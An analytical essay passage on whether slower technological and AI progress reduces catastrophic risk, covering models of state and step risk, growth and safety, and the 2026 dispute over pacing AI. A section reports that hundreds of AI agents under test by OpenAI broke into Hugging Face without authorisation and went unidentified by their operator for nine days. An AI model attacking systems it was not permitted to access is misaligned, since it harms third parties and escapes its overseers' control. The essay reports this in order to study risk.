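Computer networks provide the clearest cases of damage that spreads faster than people can correct it. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed Windows computers. The company withdrew the update 78 minutes later, but by then it had disabled about 8.5 million devices, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines, according to Microsoft.

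Withdrawing the update did not repair computers that had already crashed, and technicians had to fix many of them by hand. CrowdStrike reported that 97 percent of its Windows sensors were back online by 25 July and about 99 percent by 29 July. The correction time was just over an hour, but recovery took more than a week. The simple calculation in the previous section, which multiplies damage per year by correction time, leaves out harm that continues after the fault is corrected.

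The failure grounded flights and disrupted hospitals, but it used up very little of society's margin for error. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated that the outage cost the largest American companies $5.4 billion, about 0.005 percent of world output.

In January 2003, a self-copying program called Slammer spread even faster than the CrowdStrike update. It infected more than 90 percent of vulnerable computers within ten minutes, according to *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003) by David Moore and colleagues. Slammer reached at least 75,000 machines, and the CrowdStrike update affected over 100 times as many. The two cases suggest that more machines now share the same weak points, but not that faults spread faster than they did twenty years ago.

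One of the few long data series on correction time comes from the security company Mandiant. Its *M-Trends* reports show that the median time intruders spent in a network before detection fell from 416 days in 2011 to 11 days in 2024. The figures cover only cases that Mandiant investigated, and the drop exaggerates the improvement in detection because many attackers now announce themselves by demanding a ransom. Even so, the series contradicts the idea that correction times are getting longer everywhere.

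The most prominent AI incident of 2026 does not clearly break that pattern. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them. METR's investigation, published on 26 August, found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had taken part.

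The victim therefore detected the attack within five days, faster than Mandiant's median. But the company running the agents took nine days to identify them as the likely source, by which time the attack had been over for a week. METR's account became public 46 days after the attack began.

One incident can't establish a trend, and even a rising count of AI incidents would be hard to interpret, because companies may be running more agents, monitoring them more closely or disclosing more of what they find. The number of recorded natural disasters rose steeply between the 1970s and the early 2000s, and Our World in Data attributes most of that rise to better records.

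## Whether slower progress leaves more room for error

Slower progress gives people more time to find and fix mistakes, but it also keeps them exposed for longer to dangers that already exist. Which effect is larger depends on where the danger comes from.

### Risk per year and risk per step

EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* defines a state risk as the risk of being in a particular condition, and a step risk as the risk of moving to a new one. It traces the distinction to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). An asteroid strike is a state risk, because the chance of one grows with every year that people go without a defence. The first nuclear test carried a step risk, because the scientists risked igniting the atmosphere only once, and waiting another year would not have added to that risk.

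Suppose existing weapons create a 0.2 percent chance of an unrecoverable catastrophe each year until people develop a reliable defence. If that takes 50 years, the total risk is about 9.5 percent. If it takes 25 years, the total is about 4.9 percent, so faster progress reduces the risk. Now suppose the danger comes instead from ten new technologies, each with a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe when people first use it. The total risk is about 9.6 percent whether the ten arrive over 50 years or 25. But if haste doubles the risk from each technology, the total rises to about 18.3 percent.

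The real world probably contains both kinds of risk. The next table combines the two examples.

| Pace | Years needed | Total risk if haste makes no difference | Total risk if each step's risk is proportional to the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 100 | 26.0% | 22.1% |
| Normal | 50 | 18.2% | 18.2% |
| Double | 25 | 14.0% | 22.3% |

In the third column, faster progress is always safer. In the last column, the normal pace is close to the safest, and halving it is about as risky as doubling it.

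A permanent halt would avoid all ten steps but leave the yearly risk in place. At 0.2 percent a year, the chance of catastrophe reaches 63 percent after 500 years. Without new technology, people could escape that risk only by removing the existing danger, for example by agreeing to disarm.

These sums measure how likely an unrecoverable mistake is, not how wide the margin for error is. The two are related because a wider margin means fewer mistakes are unrecoverable.

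### More people with dangerous tools

Shovelain and Turchin (2018), in *The Probability of a Global Catastrophe*, consider what happens as dangerous technology gets cheaper and more groups can afford it. If n groups each have a probability p of causing a catastrophe in any year, then over T years

total risk = 1 − (1 − p)^(nT).

With 100 groups and a yearly probability of 0.00001 for each, the risk takes about 100 years to reach 10 percent and 3,000 years to reach 95 percent. Shovelain and Turchin then assume the number of groups grows exponentially. They conclude that the risk would go from negligible to overwhelming within a "dangerous decade", which could begin as early as the 2020s.

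Their paper is an unfinished draft, and its main example miscalculates the risk. It multiplies the final number of groups by the total number of years, as if all the groups had existed from the start. This gives a risk of about 99 percent after 20 years, whereas adding up the groups year by year gives about 36 percent. The example also doubles the number of groups every 1.4 years instead of the stated two.

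The claim of a dangerous decade still largely holds after these corrections. For the total risk to rise from 5 to 95 percent, the accumulated exposure has to grow about 58-fold, or just under six doublings. If the number of groups doubles every two years, that takes about 12 years. A lower p makes this period start later but hardly changes its length.

The result depends on the number of capable groups growing exponentially while defences stay the same. Nuclear weapons have not spread that way. The number of nuclear-armed states grew from one in 1945 to nine in 2006, doubling about every 19 years, and governments partly controlled which states could acquire the weapons.

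In this model, if the number of groups doubled every four years instead of every two, the dangerous period would begin later and last about 23 years. But because the world would take twice as long to reach any given number of groups, it would accumulate about twice the exposure on the way. Slower progress alone therefore postpones the catastrophe without preventing it. To prevent it, people would have to use the extra years to limit the number of groups or make each one less dangerous. Shovelain and Turchin suggest a global licensing and monitoring system, similar to the stronger governance that Bostrom proposes for a vulnerable world.

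### Growth that pays for safety

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that faster progress usually makes long-term survival more likely. Their simplest model contains only state risk. The hazard rate δ (delta), the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, depends on the level of technology A. Total exposure X is the hazard added up over all future time, and the probability of surviving is e^(−X). Adding up over levels of technology instead of years gives the same total:

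X = ∫ δ(A) dt = ∫ δ(A)/(dA/dt) dA.

The speed of progress, dA/dt, is now in the denominator, so moving through a dangerous level twice as fast halves the exposure there. A speed-up therefore reduces X if X is finite. If X is infinite, catastrophe is certain, and a temporary speed-up doesn't change that. Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate this with an imagined return to the technology of 1924. The world might be safer at first, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

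This argument assumes that dangerous levels of technology are followed by much safer ones. Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that the simple model gives no reason to expect this, so they add a government that can give up consumption to buy safety. Society consumes a share x of what its technology allows, and the hazard is

δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β,

where δ̄ is a constant, α is how strongly technology raises the hazard, and β is how strongly consuming a smaller share lowers it. They assume that β is greater than α. A society could then always reduce the danger by keeping its consumption constant and spending all further growth on safety.

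Whether society chooses to do so depends on a third number, γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. When γ is above 1, people eventually care much more about staying alive than about consuming more. The hazard rises while society is poor, peaks, and then falls fast enough that civilisation may last. When γ is 1 or less, catastrophe is certain sooner or later. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call the rise and fall in hazard an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar pattern economists have described for pollution.

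In their illustration, the hazard is 0.1 percent a year today and peaks in about 25 years, and civilisation has a 65 percent chance of long-term survival. Jumping ten years ahead would raise that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points.

The illustration also requires enormous sacrifices. With the values Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose, the share of potential consumption that people keep falls by at least 1.2 percent a year once the hazard has peaked, so a century later society would be giving up at least 70 percent of what it could consume. People could still become richer because technology would have improved so much, but no government has come near such a policy. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that the world spent about $100 million in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risk, but they consider this far too low a measure of safety effort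 because it omits regulation and work on smaller disasters.

Rivalry could prevent spending on safety, however rich society becomes. A comment on the forum copy of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an earlier draft of the same research, points out that states may develop dangerous weapons because they fear conquest. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also notes that a lack of coordination could keep humanity from spending enough on safety.

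### When acceleration raises the risk

Trammell and Aschenbrenner provide a counterexample to their own argument. Suppose the hazard is A/(1 + t)², where A is the level of technology, so that protection improves only with time. If A grows as (1 + t)^0.5, total exposure is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14 percent. If A grows as (1 + t)^1.5, total exposure is infinite and the chance of survival is zero. Faster progress is fatal here because protection can't speed up with it. MacAskill and Moorhouse have a similar worry, that institutions learn at a fixed human pace.

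Another version of the model adds step risk by making the hazard depend on the speed of progress as well:

δ = δ̄ × A^α × (dA/dt)^ζ × x^β.

If safety policy never changes, the exponent ζ (zeta) determines how speed affects total risk. When ζ is 1, speed makes no difference, as in a game of Russian roulette with a fixed number of shots. Acceleration lowers total risk when ζ is below 1 and raises it when ζ is above 1. The earlier example in which doubling the pace doubles the risk of each step corresponds to a ζ of 2.

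A government that chooses the best policy can change this result. Once it has started to sacrifice consumption for safety, a brief acceleration lowers total risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 with the values in the illustration. The limit is much higher here partly because of an assumption that one safety measure can cover many experiments at once. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases can do this, but protective equipment can't, because every laboratory needs its own. Trammell and Aschenbrenner don't treat this version as a thorough study of step risk.

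In the abstract of their revised paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) say that the growth rate with the least risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". But according to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), growth can be too fast if risk rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation.

*AI acceleration*, an essay in the newsletter *Faster, Please!*, draws a stronger conclusion from the 2024 paper. It argues that if making AI safe takes ten steps, taking them in five years instead of 20 means less exposure to risk. This is true if the danger comes from waiting between steps, but if the steps themselves are dangerous, a faster schedule doesn't reduce that danger and may add the risks of haste. Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that their paper is not an argument against regulating risky technologies, since stricter regulation is one of the main ways growth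 lowers risk in their model.

### Thorstad's challenge

The time of perils hypothesis is the belief that humanity is passing through a temporary period of high danger. The philosopher David Thorstad challenged it in *Existential Risk Pessimism and the Time of Perils* (2022).

If the risk of extinction is 20 percent every century, humanity will survive about four more centuries on average. If the risk is 20 percent this century but 0.1 percent in each century after that, the average is about 800 centuries. So people who think that the risk is high now but that humanity will probably have a very long future must expect the risk to fall by a huge factor and stay low. Thorstad argues that the usual reasons for expecting this, such as growing wisdom or the settlement of space, are too weak.

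Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that earlier writers had mostly asserted the hypothesis, and they offer their model as a better defence. Thorstad had criticised an earlier draft for linking risk to consumption, when the most feared dangers, such as engineered pathogens, come from new technology. The 2024 model links risk to technology, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe it withstands his criticism. But they chose the condition that β exceeds α because survival would otherwise require consumption to collapse, not because of measurements of either number, so the model shows how risk could fall but doesn't establish that it will.

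If Thorstad is right and the hazard never falls far enough, a catastrophe will happen eventually at any pace. Slower progress could still be worthwhile because it might give humanity more time. If progress stopped at a hazard of 0.01 percent a year, humanity would last 10,000 years on average, compared with about 1,000 if progress continued and the hazard settled permanently at 0.1 percent. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that acceleration can shorten civilisation's life expectancy in this way.

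### How much risk growth is worth

Charles Jones asks a different question in *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023). He wants to know how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for higher living standards. In his simple model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption at a rate g and carries a risk δ of killing everyone. People should go on until

v = g/δ,

where v is the value of a year of life divided by yearly consumption. Jones puts v at about 6 in the United States today, based on a year of life worth $250,000 and consumption of $40,000 per person. As people get richer, v rises, because they have more to lose and extra consumption matters less to them.

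He assumes that AI would raise growth to 10 percent a year, a deliberately generous figure, and carry a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction, a figure he describes as made up. On these assumptions, people should stop when v reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on γ, defined as before.

| γ | Years of AI-driven growth | Consumption multiplied by | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
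| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

If the risk is 2 percent a year instead of 1, g/δ is 5, which is below 6, so people should not start at all, whatever the value of γ.

The prospect of longer lives raises the risk people should accept by more than the prospect of greater wealth does. In a second model, Jones treats adopting AI as a single gamble. With a γ of 2, people should accept a risk of catastrophe of up to 4.9 percent in return for growth of 10 percent a year. If AI also halved the death rate, they should accept up to 29 percent. The value of extra consumption falls quickly as people get richer, but a lower risk of dying from disease directly offsets a higher risk of dying in a catastrophe.

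Jones's answer is about how far to go with AI, not how fast. If AI produced both growth and danger at twice the rate, g/δ would stay the same, and people would stop at the same level of consumption in half as many years, with the same total risk. The model assumes that each gain carries a fixed amount of risk. Jones notes that safety research might lower that amount, in which case it could be best to delay using AI until further reductions are impossible. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma'*, added the option of a pause to Jones's model. In August 2025 he reported an error in his code. In the corrected results, a pause was worthwhile in some cases where it had not been in the original.

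### Changing the order of inventions

In 2002, Bostrom proposed delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, rather than changing the pace of technology as a whole. He calls this differential technological development.

Suppose a dangerous technology will arrive in 10 years and a defence against it in 15, with a 2 percent chance of catastrophe each year in between.

| Policy | Danger arrives | Defence arrives | Total risk |
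|---|---|---|---|
| No change | Year 10 | Year 15 | 9.6% |
| Everything twice as fast | Year 5 | Year 7.5 | 4.9% |
| Everything half as fast | Year 20 | Year 30 | 18.3% |
| Only the defence speeds up | Year 10 | Year 10 | 0% |
| Only the danger slows down | Year 15 | Year 15 | 0% |

Changing the overall pace of progress only lengthens or shortens the dangerous gap, but changing the order in which technologies arrive can remove it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner similarly think that supporting vaccines while discouraging technologies for engineering pathogens may well reduce pandemic risk more than speeding up or slowing down all research.

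Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, popularised a version of this idea as "defensive acceleration" in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He wants to speed up technologies that make attack harder, such as better air filtration, early disease detection and more secure software. He also wants them to work without a powerful central authority, because he fears that a government strong enough to prevent every disaster could cause one itself.

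The main objection is that many technologies both protect people and endanger them. A program that finds software flaws can help its owner repair or exploit them. Research on how a virus spreads can lead to a vaccine or a weapon. Even a purely defensive device can be dangerous. For example, a country with a reliable missile shield could attack others without fearing retaliation. This is von Neumann's argument that the useful and harmful branches of science are too intertwined to separate.

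The objection is weaker for technologies that are almost useless to an attacker, such as air filters. When a tool is useful to both attackers and defenders, its developers can still influence who gets it first. For instance, they can give software companies time to find and repair flaws before anyone else can use the tool to search for them. But this works only while outsiders can't build the same tool, and it does little against attacks with no known defence.

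### The dispute over pacing AI in 2026

In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI progress (Amodei, 2026). Days earlier, researchers at the company had warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* summarises his two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development, which could take progress beyond what people understand and control, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without authorisation.

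Amodei wanted capabilities to improve slowly enough for work on preventing harm to keep up, but he did not ask for a halt. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used it to make their models more reliable. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, it would double three times in one year and six times in two.

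Amodei's plan begins with outside evaluators who work inside each company and check whether it follows its own safety rules. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law prevents such agreements. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. He also wants tighter controls on exports of AI chips, so that China does not overtake the United States during a slowdown.

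He warned that within six to 12 months, misaligned agents could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That would be far worse than any AI incident so far, but society could still recover, since $500 billion is only about half a percent of world output. The case for slowing down now therefore depends on whether later models could cause even more damage.

Both leading companies had already paused some of their work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes a two-week pause in part of its training and a longer delay to its largest planned training run, which restarted on 28 August. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and suspended some higher-risk training for several weeks. In late September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models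 until it had better safeguards. These pauses were meant to repair particular weaknesses before work continued, which is a narrower purpose than that of Amodei's plan. If the doubling time is four months, a two-week pause lasts only about an eighth of that time.

Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to control the pace of frontier AI development. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, a newsletter essay signed "Alberto," reports that Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported Amodei.

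Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that the whole industry did not need to slow down. According to ETV Bharat, he pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. His example implies that companies can judge each case for themselves. That may be enough when a fault mainly threatens the company's own customers and reputation. It is less convincing when a mistake could harm everybody, because a company that waits bears all the disadvantages of the delay while others get most of the benefit.

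President Trump rejected a slowdown because he sees AI as a contest between countries. Alberto quotes him saying "whoever wins AI wins". On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord has no legal force, and the Associated Press described it as a way for the companies to police themselves. Chinese state media were also hostile, with the Global Times calling Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI industry and protect American dominance.

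Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes principles for AI legislation. He argues that the risk of disaster depends on how carefully companies train, test and restrain their AI systems, rather than being fixed like the odds of a dice roll. In terms of the models above, he thinks the risk per step is not constant. If he is right, extra time can help even when the number of steps stays the same.

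### What a pause has to achieve

A pause widens the margin for error only if people become better at preventing, noticing or absorbing mistakes while it lasts. If they don't, they face the same risks later, in addition to the risks they ran while waiting.

The required improvement can be small. In the earlier example, each of ten steps carries a 1 percent risk and the background risk is 0.2 percent a year. A two-year pause adds about 0.4 percentage points of background risk, so it lowers the total risk if the lessons learned reduce the risk of each later step from 1 percent to just under 0.96 percent. If they halve the risk of each step, the total risk is about 5.3 percent, instead of 9.6 percent without a pause.

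How much safety researchers can learn during a pause depends partly on whether they need more advanced models to study. If the important faults appear only in the next generation, researchers may learn little. Amodei thinks they can still learn plenty from present models, which he calls an "almost endless gold mine of insight".

If developers rush to catch up after a pause in training, they could undo the safety gained from it. During the pause, chipmakers can keep improving their chips and researchers can collect ideas to try when it ends. Suppose developers normally take one risky step a year, pause for two years, and then take four steps in the next two years to catch up. At 1 percent a step, the total risk over the four years without a pause is 3.9 percent. If the rush doubles the risk of each step, the total is 7.8 percent. What developers learn during the pause would have to halve the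 risk of each step to cancel the effect of the rush. A lasting limit on the rate of progress avoids this problem better than a pause with a fixed end date.

Competition also raises the required improvement. If a careful company stops for two years while a less careful rival continues, and this increases the background risk to 3 percent a year, the risk of each later step would have to fall from 1 percent to about 0.4 percent to make up for it. The careful company might also lose its lead and much of its influence over how others behave. Alberto sees room for a coordinated slowdown because OpenAI and Anthropic are well ahead of everyone else, including Chinese companies, but that room would disappear if they lost their lead.

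Dario Amodei says Anthropic competes at the frontier to show that responsible practices are possible and to encourage rivals to copy them. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that this sometimes works, but argues that it also encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence. He considers Anthropic's safety standards far too low to justify adding to that race.

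An agreement would reduce the pressure on companies only if they believed that everyone was complying. Evaluators embedded in American companies could provide some of that assurance, because they would see training runs that outsiders can't. Amodei acknowledges that compliance by authoritarian states would be much harder to verify.
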